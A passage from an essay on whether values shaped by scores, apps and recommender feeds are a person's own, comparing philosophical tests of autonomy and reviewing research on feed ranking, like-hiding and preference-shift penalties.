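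A workable reading would lie between these. We could ask whether the person is likely to meet evidence of the change in ordinary life. A boy whose family praises finished chores and ignores clever remarks will meet it when he has dinner with other families. The photographer may not if all her photographer friends joined the app when she did, because their tastes will have changed together and nobody will find her pictures strange.

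Changes to a metric are even harder to notice. Nguyen suggests that people who rely on a device like a Fitbit may have an extended value system, much as a notebook can serve as part of someone's memory. If so, part of the standard they judge by is in the device. Suppose the photographer's app starts adding a like whenever someone looks at a picture for three seconds, without telling her. She still believes that a good picture is one with many likes, so even careful introspection would reveal no change, but different pictures now count as good. On the intermediate reading, this change fails the condition, which seems right.

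Noticing a change only helps if the person can judge it, which raises the problem of the altered reviewer again. Judging it by the practical identity she had beforehand would mean rejecting many conversions that people are glad of, such as a soldier's change of heart about violence. But if she judges by the identity she has afterwards, she will approve of any change that goes deep enough. Asking whether she would have accepted each step at the time is too weak a test for gradual changes, since a photographer who only ever becomes slightly fonder of sunsets may never meet a step she would refuse.

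The best reply is that capture seldom changes all of a person's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christine Korsgaard's view that each of us has several practical identities. The photographer might also be a daughter, a friend and someone who dislikes showing off. She can judge her new standard from any of these identities, even if she no longer has another standard for photographs. She may notice that she has begun to plan her father's birthday around good light for photographs. This reply works better for her than for John and Shelley, whose concern with step counts had already spread to their friendships and their evenings.

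### When the person chose it

The woman who bought a running app for its streaks, because she didn't trust her willpower, passes all these historical tests. She wouldn't feel alienated on learning how she came to care about streaks, because she planned it. Nobody bypassed her judgement, and even if the app had, Mele would make an exception for her, provided she had arranged for it. She can notice the change in herself, since she bought the app to bring it about. If she also passes Frankfurt's test, neither her attitudes nor her history gives us a reason to deny that the value is hers.

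But on Nguyen's definition she is captured, because she lets an unbroken streak determine what being fit means and has never adapted that standard. The two results are compatible because the tests were designed to check whether a value is a person's own, while Nguyen's main complaint is that a ready-made value may fit her badly. Her agreement can be informed and sincere and still leave every detail to someone else, as when a person accepts a software licence.

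The historical tests could require that she keep agreeing, but she probably would, each morning, if she judged how things were going by the length of her streak. Requiring that she has changed the value in some way would wrongly exclude the climber who tried the difficulty scale for a year, found that it suited her and kept it as it was.

A bad history can also make a value seem less a person's own than it is. The man whom a sect brainwashed into measuring his worth by his donations later turned that value into a generosity of his own. He can now look back on the sect with horror without feeling alienated from his giving to his neighbours. He acquired his value in a far worse way than the runner, who has never reconsidered her streak. If the streak is still less her own than his generosity is his, the reason must be what each of them has done with the value since, and whether she would give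 up the streak if it stopped doing her any good.

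## Tests of endorsement: content, answerability and openness to revision

Approval and history can't explain why the former sect member's generosity seems more his own than the runner's streak seems hers. Some philosophers also consider whether a value is worth having. Others consider how a person responds when someone questions the value, or whether she would change it if it harmed her.

### Sour grapes and deformed desires

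In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. The fox now prefers to go without grapes and feels no conflict, so he would pass Frankfurt's test. Elster contrasts him with someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can get.

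The photographer partly resembles the fox. She can still walk to the quay and photograph rope, but she can't get thousands of people to look at the pictures. If she decided rope was a dull subject because her pictures of it never attracted an audience, she dismissed something she couldn't have.

Elster's idea fits awkwardly with the tailoring argument, because Nguyen recommends adjusting values to circumstances, and the fox did that when it stopped wanting grapes it couldn't reach. Nguyen borrows a happier example from Jane Jacobs, who observed that people in dense cities learn to cherish privacy. They avoid needless eye contact and stay out of nearby conversations, since otherwise the crowd would overwhelm them. They too have adapted to something they can't change, but unlike the fox, which never tasted the grapes, they learned what suits them by living in the city.

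Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) adds a limit on content. Khader is concerned with preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, and that the person formed in bad conditions and probably wouldn't have formed in better ones. A malnourished woman might think it right, for example, to eat less than her sons. Khader doesn't conclude that such women lack autonomy, because many are choosing the best option they have, and she wants aid workers to deliberate with them about what would help. Few values that people take from apps threaten basic flourishing. A girl who goes hungry to meet a calorie counter's target might meet Khader's criteria, but the photographer wouldn't.

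Some theories of rational choice count a desire as rational if the person would still have it when fully informed and mentally healthy. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2020), Anita Superson argues that such tests don't exclude deformed desires, such as a woman's slavish desire to serve, because the woman can know every fact about her marriage and still want to be subservient. Superson therefore adds a requirement inspired by Kant, under which deformed desires are irrational for anyone who appreciates her own equal worth.

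Information might change the photographer's desire just as little, since she could learn every weight in the ranking formula and still want likes. Superson's requirement wouldn't exclude her desire either, because judging pictures by likes doesn't imply that she matters less than anyone else. It would exclude the attitude of a teenager who thinks classmates with more followers deserve better treatment than she does.

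Tests of content are hard to apply from outside. One woman may give up her career because she thinks her husband matters more, and another because childcare costs more than she earns. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell a deformed desire from a sensible response to a bad situation.

### Being able to recognise reasons

Jonathan Knutzen makes a more general case in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2020). He calls a view formal if it sets no limits on what people can autonomously choose and doesn't require that they be able to recognise good reasons. Frankfurt's and Christman's views are both formal. Knutzen thinks autonomy also requires normative capacity, the ability to recognise the values and reasons that bear on a choice and to act on them. A person with this capacity can still choose badly.

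Knutzen's main argument is that we let adults make foolish choices partly because we regard them as responsible for what follows. A formal view can explain why a choice reveals what someone is like, but he doubts that this is enough for responsibility. He compares people without normative capacity to blindfolded dart throwers, whom we could hardly criticise for missing. He also imagines a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. We would have more reason to let her if she could appreciate what was at stake than if she merely had a settled outlook of her own.

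Knutzen then considers ignorance. Not knowing the risks of smoking makes a smoker less autonomous, and many formal theorists can accept this. Another smoker knows the risks but doesn't realize that her health gives her any reason to avoid them. She seems just as ignorant, and Knutzen sees no principled reason to count ignorance of facts against autonomy but not ignorance of values. Last, he argues that we think autonomy is worth promoting, and that it is easier to see why if autonomy includes normative capacity. Parents, for example, want their children to appreciate good options as well as have them.

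When the photographer compared her like counts, she overlooked the difference in audience, so even a formal theorist could say this mistake reduced her autonomy. If she learns the figures but can no longer see anything good in the rope study, Knutzen's argument would apply to her if she is missing something. That is hard to establish, because experienced people disagree about photographs, whereas nearly everyone agrees that lung cancer is bad. The argument is stronger when pursuing a step count ruins someone's knees than when pursuing likes changes the photographer's taste.

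### The objection from paternalism

If we can show that someone fails to see what is good for her, we may seem entitled to choose for her. According to Knutzen, Christman fears that people would have less protection from interference the worse their judgement is, and that governments would set up programmes to correct their citizens' values.

Knutzen replies that everyone above some threshold of normative capacity has the right to make their own choices, however badly they use it. We can set the threshold low and ignore differences above it, as egalitarians already do when they treat people of unequal abilities as equals. He borrows Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", which here means not making fine distinctions between people's competence. Hospitals could keep their simple tests of whether patients understand a treatment, because officials who tried to measure patients' grasp of what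 matters in life would make mistakes and might abuse their power. He adds that a theory of what autonomy is doesn't settle whether the state may promote it.

These replies protect the photographer from a brother who wants to delete her app. They also make the test less useful here, because if nearly every adult meets the threshold, so does nearly every adult whose values have been captured. Her brother can still show her the rope study and ask what she thinks of it now.

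### Answering for a value

Westlund, in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says she has never been strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self. When she calls a motive someone's own, she means mainly that the person is answerable for it. On her view, people govern themselves if they are disposed to answer for their commitments when others question them, whether or not those commitments are good.

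Her best-known case is the deferential wife, which the philosopher Thomas Hill invented. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She forms few values of her own and counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to live this way. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, another Stanford Encyclopedia entry, treats such examples as hard cases because feminists disagree about whether they illustrate diminished autonomy.

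Westlund imagines a friend talking to a deferential wife about a move to Minneapolis. The wife can say that her husband wants to go, but if asked why that should settle it, she can only appeal to his wishes again. Someone who always defers to her mother because her mother is wise and loves her can do better, because she can explain what deferring does for her. The dissertation *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife* compares the wife with an anti-feminist friend who defers just as completely but has autonomously committed herself to it. The anti-feminist friend passes Westlund's test if she is ready to defend the arrangement, even though the two households look the same.

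A user who can only cite the number resembles the wife. Suppose a man who posts pictures of his dinners has stopped cooking stews because they get no likes. When a friend asks whether he used to enjoy eating them, he replies that noodles do much better. When she asks why that should matter at his own table, he shows her the figures. The photographer can give a better answer if someone asks why likes matter. She can say that photography is a way of reaching people, and she may start to wonder whether a like shows that she has reached anyone.

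Friends can apply this test in conversation without reconstructing anyone's history, but researchers who have only a record of someone's clicks can't apply it. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, favours a dialogical account of this kind because a person's own experience of her autonomy can conflict with other people's verdicts on it.

A score makes it easy to justify oneself, while a photographer who loves wet rope may struggle to explain why. Westlund could answer that she requires a willingness to take the question seriously, and that this doesn't require eloquence. Someone who mumbles and goes home troubled would then pass more clearly than someone who recites figures. That seems right, but it means that the friend at lunch has to tell a serious answer from a well-practised one.

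*Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's approach, argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. For example, a wedding photographer who gets all her bookings through an app might be able to carefully defend her concern with followers. We could hold her responsible for what she posts, but if she would lose her income by caring about anything else, she has little control over her working life. Yet if we say she isn't autonomous, we may be dismissing commitments she has thought hard about, and Westlund developed her view to avoid this.

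### Aspiring to a value

Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that nobody can acquire a value just by endorsing it. Her argument also explains why it is hard to review a value one already has. Suppose the photographer wonders whether likes are worth caring about. If she answers as someone who cares about likes, she has assumed what she wanted to find out. If she answers as someone who cares only about friendship and craft, she learns what such a person should value, but she isn't that person. She could instead check whether likes fit with her other values. If they don't, she has learned that she ought to change, but she hasn't changed yet.

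Callard thinks people do change their values through their own efforts, in a process she calls aspiration. For example, someone living in Osaka eats superb food and suspects there is more to it than he can taste. He can't say what he is after, because it includes the pleasure of distinctions he can't yet make. Callard calls his reason for going on proleptic, meaning that part of it makes sense to him now and he will fully understand the rest only once he has become the person he is trying to be. He may rely on a teacher at first, but he needs less and less support.

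A score fixes what counts as success from the start. On her first morning with a step counter, a woman knows that success is 10,000 steps, and ten years later it still is. She can get better at reaching the target without learning anything about why it matters. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, Callard distinguishes aspiration, in which people learn the value of what they pursue, from ambition, in which they make large changes in the world without learning why they are making them. An influencer who gains a million followers and never finds out what an audience is good for has been ambitious in this sense. Callard also thinks that nobody can aspire to something worthless, such as being a gangster, because it has no value to learn. Her account therefore includes a test of content, and to apply it to the influencer we would first need a view about whether popularity has any worth.

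Nguyen cites Callard's work but notes that, on her account, acquiring a value must begin with a desire to become the kind of person who has it. Tailoring can begin more casually. Nguyen avoided most exercise for his first two decades because he thought it meant burning calories on a treadmill. He then tried several sports and found that long-distance running calmed him, while deadlifting gave him a few moments of intense focus. He could learn this without first wanting to become an athlete.

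Tailoring can also end differently from aspiration. A student who works for ten years to hear in Bach what her teacher hears, and succeeds, could be a model aspirant. But the friend who taught Nguyen about jazz would have been disappointed with that result.

Aspiration is hard to recognise from someone's past behaviour. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang 2025) defends personalized AI advisers that rely on a theory such as Callard's to judge changes in a user's values. Matthieu Queloz objects that if a user disowned a value, such an adviser could tell her that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she might find this hard to resist. Lang replies that she *should* find it hard to resist, as she would if 30 friends and relatives gave her the same evidence, or if she found the pattern in her own diaries.

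This is a good reply if she is in a passing mood, but an aspiration also begins as an exception to a long pattern. When the photographer first suspects that the rope was worth photographing after all, her record consists of two years of sunsets.

### Being able to change course

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) begins a series of essays by claiming that human values are malleable. She then asks which value changes are legitimate, meaning that they came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new value is.

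Ammann imagines three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and listens attentively for weeks until he comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley's recommender system keeps offering videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa largely lost that ability. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody applied pressure like the cult's, but Finley had no earlier sense that jazz was worth pursuing, and the company running the system chose the videos for commercial reasons and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

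People sometimes have good reason to give up the power to stop a change. A woman might check into a clinic that takes away her phone for a month, expecting to be glad of it afterwards. Ammann accepts that her standard will rule out some changes people would welcome, and thinks this is worth it to avoid much worse ones. She also worries about systems that keep values from developing. If George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby and it bases its suggestions only on what he already values, he may never come across the one that would have changed what he cares about.

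### Whether the ability to revise is enough

The ability to revise a value is too weak a test of endorsement. The photographer could delete her app tonight, so she would pass, as would nearly everyone else who uses such an app. Requiring an actual revision would wrongly exclude the climber who kept the difficulty scale. It would also be too easy to satisfy, since someone could change her standards every week out of boredom.

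Knutzen faces a similar choice, because people can have normative capacity without using it. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher T. H. Green between the freedom that makes us responsible for our choices and the freedom we achieve by choosing well. Someone who can respond to reasons is responsible for her choices and has a claim against interference, but she achieves the second kind of freedom only by using that ability successfully.

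We can treat revision the same way. Because the photographer can give up likes, she is responsible for what she posts, and her brother has a reason to leave her phone alone. But this ability doesn't show that she has adapted the value to herself. Nguyen treats his step count as a controlled proxy because he actually reviews it sometimes.

To endorse a value, a person must have tested it at some point, though she need not have changed it. She has tested it if she has lived by it, her experience bears on whether it suits her, and she would have changed it had that experience been bad. The climber meets this condition if a miserable year would have led her to look for another standard. Someone three weeks into a hobby may not yet have any relevant experience to review. An injury or a long spell of boredom is probably a better occasion for a test than a scheduled review, because it gives the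 person a reason to doubt the value.

### Four people compared

The tests give different results even in fairly simple cases. The table compares the photographer and the runner with two new people. All four are content with their values and would defend them in a calm moment.

The first example is a viewer who used to care most about civil liberties. After two years of a feed full of crime stories, he puts public order first. He thinks he always did, and his friends, who watch the same things, have no reason to correct him. He enjoys arguing about politics and listens to the replies. The second is a woman who gave up meat when a friend persuaded her that farm animals suffer needlessly. A year later, dreading every dinner at her grandmother's, she decided never to buy meat but to eat what her grandmother had already cooked.

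| What the test requires | Photographer | Runner | Viewer | Convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present attitudes that support the value (Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman, Karlan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No alienation on learning its history (Christman) | Depends on her reaction | Yes | Depends on his reaction | Yes |
| Nobody bypassed the person's judgement (Mele) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| A real chance of noticing the change (Buijsman and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
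| Not writing off what was out of reach (Elster) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent with basic flourishing (Khader) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent with one's equal worth (Superson) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Able to recognise and act on reasons (Knutzen) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Ready to answer for the value (Westlund) | Yes | Only for buying the app | Yes | Yes |
| Acquired by aspiring to it (Callard) | No | No | No | No |
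| Able to slow, stop or redirect the change (Ammann) | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Tested against experience and adapted if necessary (Nguyen) | No | No | No | Yes |

The runner does well on a test of history because she planned the whole thing, but she has trouble answering for what she does now. She can tell a friend that she bought the app because she was lazy, but if the friend asks why she is running with a fever, she can only say that it is day 200.

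The viewer can defend his politics as readily as the convert defends her diet, but he never noticed the change, and repeated exposure caused much of it. It is unclear whether he passes Knutzen's test, because the feed may have misled him about how much crime there is. He may also have been watching for the pleasure of feeling outraged, like the news consumers Nguyen and Bekka Williams describe in *Moral Outrage Porn*. Such people have an incentive to adopt whatever moral beliefs make outrage easier to feel. If so, his new priorities may depend more on what gratifies him than on any reason to hold them.

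The convert fails only Callard's test. Her friend showed her that vegetarianism followed from her existing belief that needless suffering is bad. Callard calls it self-cultivation when people bring themselves into line with values they already hold, and she finds nothing wrong with it. Failing to aspire therefore can't show that a value isn't someone's own.

No other test gives the same four answers as Nguyen's idea of adaptation. Ammann's comes closest, because it also ranks the convert above the other three. The two tests would agree in these cases if Ammann's required people to have used their power to change course when experience gave them reason to. Callard's contrast helps explain why scores so often prevent adaptation, since people have little reason to reconsider a finished target. A person can fail to adapt without being captured. The viewer hasn't adapted his new priorities, but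 he doesn't meet Nguyen's definition of capture because his feed never presented him with an explicit value.

The runner could change her result in the last row without changing her history or her app. The next time she has a fever, she could stay in bed, lose the streak, and notice a week later whether she misses running or only the streak count.

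## Designing recommender systems around values users endorse

A fitness app can record that a runner went out on 200 mornings in a row, but the record would look the same whether she loved every run or dreaded most of them. She could learn more about her streak from a day in bed than from a year of the app's data. Recommender systems have the same problem with taps and viewing time. A company that wanted to rank posts by what its users endorse would need better evidence than engagement, and a way to act on it.

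### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but he may be hoping she will move it out of reach.

Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item at once and, if the item appeals to it, goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. If the item doesn't appeal to it, the reflective self decides. The model has four quantities:

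- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

At the start of a visit, the reflective self gets something out of it. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Therefore:

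items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all this, and doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results are:

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
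| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

The company sees the same growth in visits, from five items to eight, whether it makes the feed more moreish or more interesting, but the user benefits four times as much from the more interesting feed. If the company keeps raising *p*, which measures how moreish the feed is, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when only *p* can change, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened the app.

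The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it misjudges what they want because it infers this from their behaviour. A charity whose browser extension re-ranked people's feeds by their past behaviour would make the same mistake.

The model describes the student who watches videos until three in the morning. It doesn't help much with the photographer, because it treats what people want on reflection as what they really want, and she wants likes even on reflection.

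### Regret, self-control and apps that people wish away

Surveys and experiments confirm that what users engage with sometimes differs from what they prefer on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of posts collected for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking system would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users rated each post by whether they wanted to see posts like it. They rated the ranking system's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The system's choices also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

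*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 39%, and six weeks after the payments stopped they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. The researchers also gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. In this group, 89% used the tool, and average social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

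People who pay to limit their own behaviour have a desire they don't want to act on, and by Frankfurt's test such a desire isn't their own. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that participants would have used social media 31% less without this kind of self-control problem. The problem accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place before short videos filled most feeds, so the figures may be out of date.

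People use apps they don't endorse for reasons other than a lack of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram. The researchers then asked about a plan in which all the participating students at their university would give up the app together. On average, users were willing to pay $24 for this plan for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Among users who wished the app didn't exist but kept using it, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

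When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. The shares who had put a negative value on it when money was involved were 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram, so the app that people resented more depended on the question. The answers needn't agree, because a month's break on one campus is not the same as a world without the app, but the gap is a reason not to rely on any one way of asking.

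Controls that each user sets can't solve this problem, because it comes from what everyone else is doing. A student in this trap may have excellent self-control. She opens Instagram deliberately because everyone she knows is on it, and a time limit on her own phone would only make her miss more.

### Hiding the count

The simplest way to stop users from adopting a score as their own standard is to remove it. In 2019, Instagram and Facebook began testing a version without public like counts, known internally as Project Daisy. According to a case study by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, only the person who shared a post could still see how many likes it had.

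Accounts of what happened when Instagram hid like counts conflict. The Shorenstein Center reports that likes became less important to teenagers, that their well-being improved, and that measures of revenue and engagement fell. But in 2020 employees showed Mark Zuckerberg a slide that read "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Screenagers, a website about young people and screens. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the change had less effect than the company had expected on how people felt and how much they used the app. Perhaps teenagers worried less about likes without becoming happier overall, since a broad measure of well-being also depends on school, sleep and family.

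In 2021, the company let users choose whether to hide like counts. Facebook (2021) explained that not seeing likes was "beneficial for some and annoying to others", partly because people use the counts to see what is popular. BNN Bloomberg reports that some people used the app more after hiding likes, because they felt less pressure to perform, and others used it less. The artist Ben Grosser, who makes browser extensions that remove such numbers, doubted that the counts had so little effect. He points out in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that Mosseri himself recommended hiding likes to people who wanted to worry less.

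The trial didn't test the most important condition for value capture, which is hiding people's own like counts from them. The photographer would still have seen 150 likes on her sunset photo and 10 on her rope photo, but her audience would not. That might have made it harder for her to justify the sunset to a friend, but it wouldn't have stopped her from judging it by likes. The later option lets people hide their own counts from themselves, but people who judge their work by likes have the least reason to use it.

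A temporary change might therefore work better than a setting. The app could hide everyone's counts for a month and then ask each person whether she wants hers back. During that month, the photographer would have to judge her pictures without the number, which would give her the kind of experience Nguyen thinks people should test their values against. If she then asked for the counts back because she had learned something from them, they would be closer to a controlled proxy than they are now. Hiding them for everyone at once would also spare her the fear of being the only person who couldn't see what was popular.

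### Asking people what they want

A company could also ask users what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed. For each user, they scored roughly 20 posts, giving a post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

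But nearly all the improvement came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as before. People can still enjoy hostility toward the other party when they are thinking carefully. The researchers could reduce this hostility by favoring the less hostile post when a user had rated two equally, and this didn't increase her exposure to her own side. But that rule expressed the researchers' values, not the users'. They also had only 20 posts per person to choose from, so we don't know how many users would have welcomed a civil post from an opponent.

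Ranking by stated preferences comes closest to Watson's test of what a person would say in a cool moment, because people are calmer when answering a survey than when scrolling a feed at midnight. But the survey question was about individual posts, and someone can want more posts like the one they were shown without thinking that such posts matter.

### Ranking by chosen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people choose values instead of posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, achievement, tradition, pleasure and humility. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The system multiplies each post's scores by these weights, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals. X also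 uses a weighted sum, but it sets the weights itself and applies them to predictions of the user's behaviour.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to weight values in their own feeds, then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved several succeeded 61.5% of the time. Some people with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while some whose choices were limited complained that they couldn't adjust everything they cared about.

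The order of posts in the chosen feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (the average rank correlation was 0.06). Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's version. People who set all the sliders freely tended to move posts about the welfare of others higher.

These results show that people can recognise the effect of their choices, which is necessary for a control to be useful, but not that they endorse the resulting feed. Nobody in the experiments used the new feed for longer than one session. The sliders could also only reorder posts that X's own engagement-based filter had already selected.

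The method serves Karlan's test and inherits its limits, because it takes the ideals a person accepts now as given.

### A menu is also ready-made

A photographer opens a page of 19 sliders and finds none labeled craft or beauty. She might settle for achievement and get a feed of people announcing prizes. If she keeps that setting, she may start to describe what she loves about photography as achievement, because that was the closest word available.

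A menu of values is an explicit, simplified and standardised expression of value, so it meets the second of Nguyen's three conditions for value capture. Whether it captures a user depends on the third condition, that the simplified expression comes to dominate her reasoning. A slider that she sets once and forgets changes her feed without doing this. The danger would grow if the company told her that her feed was 82% aligned with her values, because she could then try to reach 90%.

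She also can't change what the words mean. The language model identifies posts that express caring using a definition and some examples that the researchers labelled. A woman who thinks that caring for a friend sometimes means telling him a hard truth may get only gentle posts from her slider. She still says she values caring, but someone else's measure determines what counts as caring, much as in application capture. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They had to rename several values because ordinary users didn't understand them, and they accept that even a comprehensive list can miss values that are subtle or particular to a culture.

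A second problem is that people choose from the menu with values that have already been captured. How much this matters depends on how deeply they have been captured. The academic with his citations still professes to care about understanding, so a system that ranked his reading by what he says, rather than by his clicks on highly cited papers, might lead him back to it. The photographer, though, would ask for pictures that people respond to, and the system would give her more sunsets. Asking people what they value helps those who still state values that their behaviour doesn't reflect. It can't restore a value that someone no longer mentions, or supply one to the fifteen-year-old who learned what to like from the counts.

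### Controls that users can reword

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe what they want in their own words. Someone could then ask for posts about caring only when the subject is politics, which the sliders don't allow. The researchers also want people to be able to revisit their settings, or to mark a post as fitting their values without rewriting everything. The social network Bluesky already lets users choose among ranking algorithms, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let them build their own.

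If a recommender let users describe what they want in a blank text box, the photographer's friend who knows about lenses might ask for "pictures where somebody has looked hard at something ordinary". After a week of carefully arranged photos of doorknobs, he adds "nothing staged". A month later he notices that the pictures he remembers all have bad weather in them, and he changes the description again. He is learning what he cares about by trying out a rough version of it and revising it, as Nguyen did when he gave up harder climbs for more elegant ones. A fixed menu would only have let him reweight values that somebody else had defined. Rewording the description also lets him slow or redirect a change in his values while it is happening, as Ammann asks.

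A blank text box won't protect users from value capture if they type "whatever gets the most likes". The system also has to interpret what users write, and language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries. The company faces Porter's problem again, since it can't add up a million differently worded requests and may well fall back on viewing time.

It is also unclear whether people would use such a box. Milli and colleagues say that real platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether through surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend", and Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" as an open problem. They add that users may not notice even large effects of a real control and that a fake one can make them more satisfied, which means a company could please users with a box that does nothing.

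The 89% who set time limits in the 2020 experiment did so after the researchers' surveys had walked them through choosing limits to match their own idea of the right amount of use. Fewer than a quarter of participants had expressed interest in limits beforehand, and Allcott and colleagues think the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, which would explain why few look for a remedy in a settings menu.

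For feeds, this suggests that a good first conversation may matter more than a clever control. It also suggests caution about using take-up to measure success. If 89% of users wrote a description on their first day and never changed it, their descriptions would be a new kind of ready-made value, written by users before they knew what it would bring them. The number of people who change their descriptions after a disappointing week would be a better measure.

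### Which preferences should a penalty protect?

The options so far depend on users doing something. Engineers could instead penalize the ranking system when it changes what people prefer, though it is hard to decide what counts as a change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed such a penalty in a 2022 paper and found, using simulated users, that a penalized system could avoid the worst shifts in preference and still get engagement.

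In the earlier example of the photographer's feed, 20 rounds of harbour scenes brought 10 expected clicks, and 20 rounds of sunsets brought 14.2 by raising her probability of clicking on one from 0.4 to 0.8. Let the penalty be 15 clicks times the distance between her final probability and a baseline. The baseline could be her starting preference, 0.4, or the preference she would have developed if the app had listed posts by date. Suppose the second is 0.6, because the people she follows post plenty of sunsets.

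| Baseline | Feed of harbour scenes | Feed of sunsets |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting preference (0.4) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 14.2 − 6 = 8.2 |
| Her preference after a feed ordered by date (0.6) | 10 − 3 = 7 | 14.2 − 3 = 11.2 |

The system shows her the harbour if it protects her starting preference. If it instead protects the preference she would have developed anyway, it shows her sunsets, because keeping her preference at 0.4 also counts as interference by that standard.

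Neither baseline is safe. Protecting people's starting preferences would have kept Daniel, in Ammann's example, from learning to love jazz with a system's help. It would also preserve values that have already been captured. If the photographer moved to a new app today, the app's penalty would help keep her attached to likes. A feed ordered by date would let her preferences change, but the changes wouldn't be especially authentic. If all her friends already work for likes, their posts will pull her toward likes too. The company also can't observe who she would have become with that feed, so it has to estimate this with a model.

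The attractive baseline is what she would endorse after trying both kinds of picture with a clear head. To use it, engineers would need to settle which test of endorsement is right and predict its result for millions of people. A penalty is easier to defend if it is used only to stop a system from planning to change someone, in any direction. People would still be free to change through what they chose to look at. This wouldn't prevent accidental shifts, but it would remove the company's reason for causing shifts on purpose. It would guard against one way of what Mele calls bypassing a person's judgement, without requiring anyone to decide what she ought to like.

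### Pauses and questions

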